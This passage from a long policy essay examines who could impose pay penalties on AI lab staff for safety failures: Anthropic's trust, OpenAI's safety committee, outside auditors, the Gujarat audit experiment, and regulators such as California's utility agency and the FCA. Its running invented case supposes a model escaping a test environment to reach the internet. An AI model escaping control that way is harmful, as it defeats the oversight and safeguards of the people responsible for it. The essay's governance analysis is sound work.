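A finding against a chief executive needs to go to someone who does not depend on the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body meant to have that independence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. Neither body has any known power over pay, though the companies could grant it.

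The reasoning behind both bodies is similar. An AI lab could do great harm to people who have no dealings with it, so it adopts a mission that includes their interests. It then asks people who would not profit from neglecting that mission to check that the company follows it. Anthropic made the argument when it announced the trust in 2023. Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, but the general public cannot, so the usual arrangements protect outsiders less as the harm a company can do to them grows.

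A trustee who owns no shares would have no financial reason to play down a near miss when deciding a pay penalty. Anthropic said in its announcement that the trust could make sure the company's leaders had incentives to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, and not to put being first to market above everything else. A penalty for skipping those checks would be one such incentive, but the announcement did not propose one.

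### How the trust works

The trust has five seats, four of which are currently filled. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

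Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and can renew indefinitely. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. A trustee who angers the chief executive therefore needs only the other trustees' confidence to stay on. One-year terms would be a weakness if the chief executive controlled renewals, as OpenAI's does for its internal Safety Advisory Group.

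Anthropic chose the trust's first five trustees after a year-long search, and only Shah remains from that group. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

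Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which its trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's own, and it has no beneficiary who could complain that a penalty hurt the share price. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can own shares.

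The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Zinner notes that one of those four seats requires an additional approval. It is unclear who gives that approval, but if the founders could block the appointment, the trust would be sure of filling only three of the seven seats, which is not a majority.

Accounts differ on whether the trust can do more than this. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But loops, who read the charter that applied before the listing, found only a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. After receiving notice, the trust would have to rely on its directors to block the action. The second account fits better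 with Anthropic's 2023 description, which mentioned notice but no veto.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's October 2026 filing set out five classes of shares. Three of them carry no claim on profits and exist only to give their holders a vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
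| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share lets them elect the three directors the trust does not choose. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

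Founders can also keep this control while giving away most of their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and would still have about $4 billion at the listing price, based on Lichtenberg's figure of about 240 million Class A shares per founder.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters report from September, said the employees' shares would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees as voting on specified protections. These accounts suggest that the founders need the employees' agreement to override the trust. They leave unclear how large a majority of employees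 that takes, and whether such a vote could reverse one decision by the trust or would have to change its powers.

Anthropic's shareholders have had some way to override the trust from the beginning. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Under an earlier version of the charter, which Longterm Wiki summarises, one route required 85% of the voting power, and another depended on 75% of the founders' voting common stock. Those thresholds are out of date. By early October 2026, loops could find no override in the charter and presumed that the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, contained one.

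Critics used to worry mainly about investors' power over the trust, as in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The listing has made that less of a concern, because Amazon and Google hold Class N shares and the founders can outvote all Class A shareholders.

The new arrangement may be worse for pay penalties, though, because the trust would be cutting the pay of the founders and employees. They would be unlikely to organise a company-wide vote to save one engineer $150,000, but given their large holdings, they might well organise one to end a penalty scheme that threatened everyone's shares.

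Anthropic defends the failsafe on the grounds that the trust is an experiment. The company wanted the trust to be hard to evade but also wanted a way to fix a bad design, and it raised the required majorities as the trust gained power. That is reasonable for an untested institution. It would be less reasonable for a body that disciplines the people who can vote to change it, but a lab could exclude pay decisions from any override.

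### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after several senior safety researchers left. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors on it. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety practices over 90 days, so Altman was helping to review his own management.

That September, OpenAI announced the committee would become an independent body led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee. The company also said the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns.

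The committee gained firmer authority in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. A charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had controlled those operations, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to the change. Both obtained commitments before letting it go ahead. Stokel-Walker reports that, under the memorandum with California, the committee belongs to the foundation and can require changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even if the release meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

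Delaware's attorney general also secured a rule that the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The rule would probably cover a decision about whether an incident was a safety failure, but it might not cover a decision about how much of somebody's pay to cancel, because a company could plausibly call that a personnel matter.

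Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board and the committee in September 2026, although he can attend the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so he would not need to be persuaded that a near miss matters.

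Many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but said of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation also owns 26% of the business. If a safety finding reduced the company's value by $100 billion, the foundation would have $26 billion less for its charitable work. Even committee members who own no shares could feel that loss as directors of the charity.

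The chief executive still makes the first decision on each release, so the committee has to step in to change it. OpenAI adopted new safety rules in November 2026, and the committee's role under them is unclear.

### Giving either body power over pay

Anthropic's filing explicitly gives the trust and its trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI. Cutting one engineer's pay would ordinarily count as day-to-day management, so the trust can influence penalties only by electing directors who take safety failures seriously and removing those who do not.

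The smallest change would be for Anthropic's board to let only trust-elected directors decide pay penalties. The board could do this by an ordinary resolution, whether or not it used the exemption from having an independent compensation committee. But the board could reverse the resolution later, perhaps just before a difficult case.

Another way would be to write the penalty into new share awards, which are contracts. Their terms could make unvested shares lapse if the trust, or a panel it appoints, finds the holder responsible for a serious safety failure. The finding would take effect without a board vote. As with any new malus clause, this would mostly not apply to existing awards.

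The third possibility is to grant the power in the company's charter, since Delaware law allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people. Changing the charter generally requires the board's approval and a majority of shareholders' votes. The founders have 50.1% of those votes, so they would have to agree to a body that could cut their own pay. If they did, the power would be harder to revoke than one granted by a board resolution, particularly if the charter also required the trust's consent to remove it.

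OpenAI would need a slightly different arrangement because the committee belongs to the foundation, while employees work for the commercial company and hold its equity. The company could name the committee in its share awards. If the company refused, the foundation could replace the directors who opposed it.

The committee might also argue that penalties for ignoring safety rules are a safety procedure, so it can already require a penalty scheme. That reading of the California memorandum seems arguable for a general scheme, but using it to take $200,000 from a named engineer would be a stretch. Amending the memorandum would settle the matter and make it harder for the company to withdraw the power without California's attorney general noticing.

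Neither body was designed to hold disciplinary hearings. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions and wanted it to focus on extreme events and long-range questions. A lab could therefore send the trust or safety committee only cases that involve top executives and cases in which safety staff say an executive ignored a warning, and leave the rest to the remuneration committee.

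### The reversal of November 2023

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's charity, which was meant to guard the mission, controlled the commercial business, and investors could not vote the directors out. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and investors also pressed the board heavily. Altman was back in four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

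The board had clear legal authority, and most of its members had no shares in the company, but neither helped much when it faced losing almost the entire staff. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and his dismissal had put that deal in doubt.

It is less clear that staff were rebelling against safety. Fortune says the board reportedly acted partly over safety concerns, but an independent review found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal. The directors also gave employees very little explanation. A body that published its findings, or at least gave staff a summary, might have kept more of their support.

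A pay penalty is also much milder than a dismissal. If a board cancelled $5 million of a chief executive's shares, the chief executive would still come to work, the company's products would be unaffected and few employees would resign in protest. Investors might object but would have little reason to panic. On this view, a body too weak to dismiss a chief executive could still be strong enough to fine one. I find that plausible for a single penalty, provided the chief executive accepts it. If the chief executive threatened to resign over it, the body would face the same kind of dispute that OpenAI's board lost.

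Penalties for groups of employees could be more dangerous. If the trust cancelled a fifth of the unvested shares of a 40-person research team, all 40 would have the same grievance, and a rival lab could hire them together and compensate them for the lost shares. Anthropic's share structure would not prevent this. It stops investors from voting out the trust's directors, but OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors in 2023 either.

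### Time, information and expertise

Members of both bodies are part-time. Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation, and Kolter is a professor. If a lab had 20 penalty cases a year and each took a member three days of reading and hearings, the work would take 60 working days, or twelve weeks, which is too much for someone with another full-time job. Limiting the body to two or three cases a year involving senior staff would cut this to less than two weeks.

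Both bodies also rely on the companies they oversee for information. Anthropic has given trustees its reports on a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before releasing the model. These reports help the trustees judge the company's general practices, but are unlikely to record that a manager pressed an engineer to finish by Friday. To learn that, the trustees would need access to messages and staff, and executives could delay or narrow that access unless the trust had a contractual right to it.

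The trust could employ its own investigator, with no equity in Anthropic. Anthropic could not dismiss that person the way OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. But Anthropic could still limit what the investigator saw, so the trust would need the right to inspect logs and interview employees without a manager present. OpenAI's committee could employ a similar investigator through the foundation, which has its own money.

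The two bodies differ more in expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its current membership fits that description. Bernanke knows a great deal about financial crises, and Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. Neither has made a career of testing AI models. Christiano, an original trustee who had founded an AI safety research organisation, now sits on OpenAI's committee with Kolter. That committee is probably better able than the trust to question an engineer's account of how a model escaped.

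Anthropic could fairly say that the trust's current job is to choose good directors, which takes judgement about people more than knowledge of software. If the trust had to decide whether an engineer should have noticed a flaw in a test environment, it would need a member with the technical knowledge to judge that. The vacant fifth seat would be an obvious place to add one.

Another objection is that mission guardians can have too much power. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept authority over the brand's social mission after Unilever bought the company. Several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever in a political dispute over where Ben & Jerry's would sell ice cream. One critic told Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they liked, however much it cost Unilever, and "couldn't easily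 be removed".

Anthropic's override is partly an answer to that problem, and OpenAI's foundation can presumably change the committee's membership. But any power to remove trustees or committee members can also be used to put pressure on them. For penalties, a sensible compromise would be to let nobody remove a trustee or committee member over a pending case, and to let the employee appeal to a different body, which could correct a serious mistake about their pay.

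### The engineer's case before the guardians

If safety staff in the invented case had to send their findings to the trust or the safety committee as well as to the chief executive, the chief executive could no longer remove the warning from the record before an outsider saw it.

At a lab with a body like Anthropic's trust, the trustees could not cut anyone's pay under present rules. They could bring the case to the four directors they elect, who could outvote the other three if they agreed and all the seats were full. The directors might accept the cuts safety staff had proposed for the engineer and the manager, and also withhold the chief executive's entire next share award. Under the charter that applied before Anthropic's listing, loops notes, the chief executive could not use the tie-breaking vote where he had a conflict of interest, which would surely include his own penalty.

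If the directors declined to act, the trust could replace them. That would be a drastic response to a dispute over one share award, and the trustees might reasonably save it for something worse. Direct power over executives' penalties would give them a more proportionate option.

A body like OpenAI's committee could halt the model's release until the lab had answered the warning and fixed the test environment. A two-month delay might cost the company far more than any pay penalty and get the chief executive's full attention. But the loss would fall on all shareholders, including the engineer and whoever had given the warning if they owned shares. Management could still take $1 million from the engineer and nothing from the manager, because the committee has no say over either person's pay.

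Giving the committee a say in pay penalties would also make its job harder. Kolter and Christiano could probably follow the technical evidence, but they would have to decide whether the logs and messages the lab had collected were complete.

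## The case for outside auditors and independent panels

An outside auditor could check whether a lab had handed over all the logs and messages about an incident, which part-time trustees and committee members would struggle to do. Financial auditors do something similar when they ask a bank to confirm a company's balance instead of relying on the company's finance department.

An outside auditor could establish whether an employee broke a safety rule, and an independent panel of arbitrators, who act as private judges, could decide how much pay the employee loses. A lab could also hire only the auditor and let its directors decide the penalty.

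### An auditor for the facts and a panel for the penalty

An outside auditor has no manager at the lab to please, and the rules can forbid auditors to own shares in the company. An auditor with several clients can also compare their safety practices, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Such an auditor would recognise the lapse if an engineer skipped a check that every other lab insists on, and could tell the directors if the skipped check was one that no other lab does.

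A lab could appoint an outside panel of a retired judge, an employment lawyer and an engineer to decide the penalty. The panel would hear from both the employee and the lab, and no member would need the chief executive's goodwill to keep a job. The lab could write into the terms of its share awards that the panel's decision is final, so that neither the chief executive nor the board could reduce the penalty.

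Having a separate panel decide penalties protects employees from an auditor's mistakes. An auditor who has spent six weeks concluding that an engineer ignored a rule will find it hard to admit misreading a log. Similarly, in American Olympic sport, an anti-doping agency tests athletes and brings doping cases, but an athlete who disputes a case can have independent arbitrators decide it.

Independent panels are expensive. If three members each charged $5,000 a day and a case took four days, the panel would cost $60,000. That is reasonable when an engineer could lose $1 million, but not for a $20,000 penalty. Panel members may also favour the lab because it might bring 20 cases a year, while each employee appears only once. American employment lawyers have long made this complaint about arbitration. An outside organisation could reduce this bias by keeping a list of qualified people and drawing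 names from it for each case.

Nor could a panel stop the directors from making up the loss in the employee's next share grant.

### The White House accord

The largest American AI companies have already agreed to use outside auditors, though not to decide anyone's pay. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should have:

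1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

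The board committee could be useful for pay penalties if the auditor reported to it directly and not through the chief executive.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". It creates no legal duties. Semafor called it "nonbinding" in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

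The companies set no dates in September but agreed on some in early December. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A lab could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December.

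The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Nothing reported about the accord suggests that they may also comment on individual employees, and it is unclear how much access they will have. To work out who was responsible for an incident, an auditor would need roughly the access of a trusted employee, including test logs, internal messages and the freedom to question staff.

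Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it. Outside evaluation of AI models already works partly this way. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluation organisations get money from both philanthropy and payments from the labs.

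An evaluator who takes no money from a lab still needs its cooperation. Labs participate voluntarily and largely set the terms, so an evaluator who publishes a harsh finding may not get to test the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this could lead evaluators to soften their conclusions. They also liken auditors who compete for a lab's business to those who "rubber-stamped" companies' finances before the 2008 crisis.

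Audit fees are large enough to matter to a small organisation. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit lasting a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. An auditor hoping to renew a $1 million contract would take a much greater risk by blaming the chief executive for an incident than by blaming an engineer, who doesn't decide on renewals.

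### Two plans for keeping auditors independent

Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to limit these pressures. Lead auditors could not own shares in the lab directly, and everyone else on the audit would have to disclose any they held. People moving between labs and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Firms would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, and standard contracts would make it harder for a lab to shop around for a lenient auditor. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

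Brundage and colleagues do not settle on a way to pay auditors. They mention insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy as possibilities, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards an alternative to companies paying their own auditors. The six companies are due to hire auditors at the same time, apparently on the usual terms.

Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would gain from more demand for audits, but strict independence rules would also limit how they could earn money, so the proposal isn't simply self-serving.

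The plan by Brundage and colleagues protects the audited company better than it protects the company's employees. A lab could correct errors in a draft report and respond to its conclusions before the auditor finalised them. The plan does not give that right to an employee whose conduct the report describes, probably because Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to judge companies rather than individuals. A lab that used such a report to cut someone's pay would have to give that person the same right.

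Dean Ball, a policy researcher who also contributed to the auditing paper, proposes a government commission in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The commission would license private bodies to certify AI companies and audit them once a year. Companies that chose to join would generally be protected from lawsuits by people harmed when a customer misused their models.

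Ball would protect the private bodies' independence partly by making their clients share the consequences of poor oversight. If a body ignored breaches, the commission could revoke its licence, and every company it had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful lab would therefore have a reason to avoid a body known for leniency. Ball also suggests making the bodies' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked at a lab off the bodies' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

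Revoking a licence would be a more credible threat in an industry with many companies. If three of the six largest AI companies used the same body, the commission could punish that body only by removing protection from all three, and might hesitate. The threat also depends on someone discovering the poor oversight. A body that ignored a chief executive's part in a near miss might never be caught, since the public would not know about the near miss.

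### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules stopped an audit firm from staying at the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify dishonest auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

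Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half at random and changed four things there:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Other factories reported paying around 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than it usually cost to take all the measurements.
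- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To check auditors' honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the other factories. The auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for tiny particles in the air and put 73% just below it. The colleges repeated the measurements and found 59% of the readings over the limit.

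Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from selecting more honest firms.

Factories also polluted less once they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

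A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for some of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. The regulator found the results convincing enough to require random assignment of auditors from 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong.

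### What a lab could copy

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. If the six companies that signed the accord each put $5 million a year into a fund, it could pay for 30 investigations a year at $1 million each. The fund would hire the investigators, so a lab could not punish an investigator by refusing to renew a contract.

A pool would also prevent any single lab from controlling a large share of an auditor's income, which is a risk when there are so few clients. An auditor that worked equally for six companies would get about 17% of its income from each. Rules in other industries often treat 10% or 15% as enough to threaten an auditor's independence, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold.

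Randomly assigning auditors would work less well for AI labs than it did in Gujarat, because there are few auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. Among the organizations that do this work, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20.

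Suppose five organisations could investigate how a model escaped from a test. One helped design the lab's tests, and two others have recently hired people from the lab, which leaves only two in the lottery. The one selected will probably deal with the lab again within a year or two, and may want access to its models for other research in the meantime.

Universities could expand the pool of auditors. Engineering colleges carried out the repeat checks in Gujarat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors. They also suggest letting people who recently left a lab do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it.

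A second team of investigators could check the same logs to confirm when an engineer approved a change, or whether a warning reached the chief executive. But whether the engineer should have noticed the danger is a matter of judgment, and two honest teams could disagree. If the fund paid investigators for agreeing with a second team on that question, they might just try to guess the other team's answer. Bonuses for accuracy should therefore apply only to facts that someone can verify.

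The evidence also has to survive until the second team arrives. A factory that has been polluting for years will probably still be polluting ten days later, but somebody can delete a message in seconds, so a lab would need to preserve all relevant records as soon as it suspected a breach.

The regulator is the hardest feature to copy. A Gujarat factory that refused an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, whereas an AI lab that disliked its randomly assigned investigator could leave a voluntary fund. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and the auditors in their study judged factories rather than the people who ran them.

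### Whether staff would still talk to auditors

Staff may hold back from auditors who can cut their pay, just as they might from safety staff with that power. This matters because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff in several departments to learn how a lab makes decisions in practice and whether that matches its written policy. The Gujarat experiment is not evidence against this concern, because its auditors could measure pollution without relying on anyone to admit it.

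A lab could have different people handle routine audits and penalty cases. Its regular auditor would report on safety controls without naming employees. If an incident looked like a breach of the rules, a separate investigator would take over, and the lab could not use anything an employee had told the regular auditor as evidence for a penalty. American air accident investigators work under similar limits. They cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence, and lawyers cannot use their official report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

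Under this arrangement, the investigator would have to establish many of the same facts again from logs and new interviews, which could add weeks to a case while the employee's shares stayed frozen. Some engineers would still worry that a frank answer might prompt the regular auditor to recommend an investigation. Smaller penalties for people who promptly report their own mistakes might persuade some of these engineers to speak.

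Employees may also have more to fear from their employer than from the auditor. In October, OpenAI dismissed its technical contact for METR. He says it was over how he had communicated with METR, and other staff will probably be more careful about what they tell outsiders. An audit contract could bar the lab from punishing anyone for answering questions honestly. That protection would be stronger if the auditor could report violations directly to the board.

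### The engineer's case before an auditor and a panel

The lab's contract with an auditor hired under the White House accord might cover only the security of the test environment. The auditor would explain that the engineer's change let the model reach the internet and recommend a technical fix. The report could be entirely accurate, but the directors would not learn from it about the manager's deadline or the warning to the chief executive. If the lab then took $1 million from the engineer, it could say that it had relied on an independent report.

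A broader contract would help only if the auditor could see the right records. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, so they would learn of the warning only if somebody chose to mention it. At the third, they can interview anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to audit a whole company that closely. Investigating one incident is a much smaller task, perhaps involving 30 people and a few weeks of messages.

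Suppose instead that the lab belonged to a shared fund. The fund would assign an investigator at random and guarantee them access to messages and staff. The investigator might find the warning within two weeks, and a second team could confirm from the logs that the chief executive had opened it before the test. After hearing from all three, a panel might take $100,000 from the engineer and $500,000 from the manager, and order the chief executive to return $5 million of shares.

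The chief executive could not dismiss the investigator or the panel members. But the lab joined the fund voluntarily, and the chief executive could pull it out before the next case unless the directors objected.

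## The case for regulators and rules that leave no discretion

A chief executive can withdraw a lab from a voluntary fund but cannot exempt it from the law. Regulators also have less financial stake in a lab than any other body that could decide penalties. Directors may own shares, safety staff draw salaries from the lab, and auditors hope for another contract. A regulator's staff work for the public, usually cannot own shares in the companies they oversee, and hold jobs that don't depend on a lab's share price. Many regulators can also compel a company to hand over messages, whereas an auditor's access depends on a contract.

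Public authorities have influenced pay in at least four ways. They have approved pay plans in advance, established facts that a company then used to cut someone's pay, ordered cuts themselves, and written rules that fix the amount. The examples below come from electricity, banking and stock market regulation, and only the electricity example concerns physical safety.

### Approving the plan: California's utilities

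In 2018, power lines belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started a fire that killed 85 people, and the company soon filed for bankruptcy. California responded in 2019 with a law, AB 1054, that set up a fund to help utilities pay for wildfire damage. The law also makes it easier for a utility with a state safety certification to pass the costs of a fire on to its customers, because regulators presume that the utility behaved reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt.

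A utility can get the certification only if the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety approves how it pays its executives, according to the agency's guide, *Executive Compensation*. Under AB 1054, the pay structure must make safety a priority and use measurable, enforceable targets. The utility may base all incentive pay on safety and withhold all of it if the utility causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone, but neither is required.

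Energy Safety approved the pay structures of PG&E and three other utilities after a public comment period, so people who live near the power lines could object to how a utility rewards its managers. An AI lab's remuneration committee would be unlikely to ask for the public's views.

The agency does not set or approve anyone's actual salary. After a fire, the utility's directors still apply the plan and decide how well the executives did, and the penalties can be small. The number of fires started by Southern California Edison's equipment roughly doubled in 2024. The utility's parent company reported cutting planned executive bonuses by 3% to 5% because of poor safety results, but most of its top executives still received larger cash bonuses than the year before.

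A regulator could insist that AI labs include a malus clause in every share award, freeze vesting during investigations and exclude the chief executive from the body that decides penalties, all without judging any incident itself. But it would need to offer something in return, as California does. The protection from lawsuits that Dean Ball proposes for certified AI companies might be valuable enough.

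### Finding the facts: Barclays and Jes Staley

In 2019 the British bank Barclays wrote to its conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that its chief executive, Jes Staley, was not close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank. Staley approved the letter. The FCA later obtained hundreds of emails, in which Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends (FCA, 2025). The two had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment.

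Staley resigned in November 2021, after regulators showed Barclays their preliminary findings. Fortune (2022) reported that the bank's remuneration committee then suspended all his unvested awards.

In October 2023 the FCA published its decision to ban Staley from senior financial jobs and fine him £1.8 million. That day the bank announced that its committee had considered the findings and cancelled awards worth £17.8 million. Barclays' *Findings of the Regulatory Decisions Committee* (2023) itemises them:

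| Award | Value |
|---|---|
| Long-term shares still subject to performance targets | £14.3 million |
| Long-term shares whose targets the bank had already assessed | £1.4 million |
| Deferred bonuses from earlier years, cancelled through malus | £2.1 million |

He also got no bonus for 2021. The regulator had not ordered any of this, yet the bank's penalty was about ten times the proposed fine. British bank pay rules already allowed the committee to impose such a penalty. The FCA supplied an account of what the chief executive had done, written by people who had never worked for him.

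That account was still provisional, because Staley took the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that reconsiders such decisions. If it had cleared him, Barclays would have cancelled £17.8 million of awards based on findings that had been overturned. In June 2025 the tribunal agreed that he had acted recklessly and upheld the ban, but it cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had withheld his shares. If a lab and a regulator both penalised the same person, they would need a similar way to account for each other's penalties.

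This division of labour also lets the regulator choose whose conduct to investigate. Barclays noted that the FCA had not investigated the bank and had made no findings against its other employees. Investigating one person may be fair when the case is about his honesty, but in the invented case, a regulator that investigated only the engineer would leave the directors with little evidence about the manager or the chief executive.

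The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority had already fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter. Barclays cut his pay by £500,000, but the board reaffirmed its support for him, according to Financial Planning Today's *Barclays CEO package cut by £500k after whistleblowing fine*. The far larger penalty came when he no longer ran the bank, though the amounts aren't directly comparable because the two episodes involved different conduct.

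### Ordering the cut: Credit Suisse

Swiss ministers went further when the bank Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 and its rival UBS took it over with government support. On 16 March the government told its finance ministry to act on the bank's pay. The ministry issued an interim order five days later and a final one on 23 May. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-3655/2023* (2025), the final order cancelled all outstanding bonuses for the executive board, half of those for managers one level below, and a quarter of those for managers two levels below. The order affected about 1,000 people.

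The order covered bonuses that the bank had promised by the end of 2022 but not paid by 21 March 2023. It also covered bonuses arising later in 2023, until the bank had repaid its emergency loans or its staff had moved to UBS's pay system (order quoted in Federal Administrative Court, 2025).

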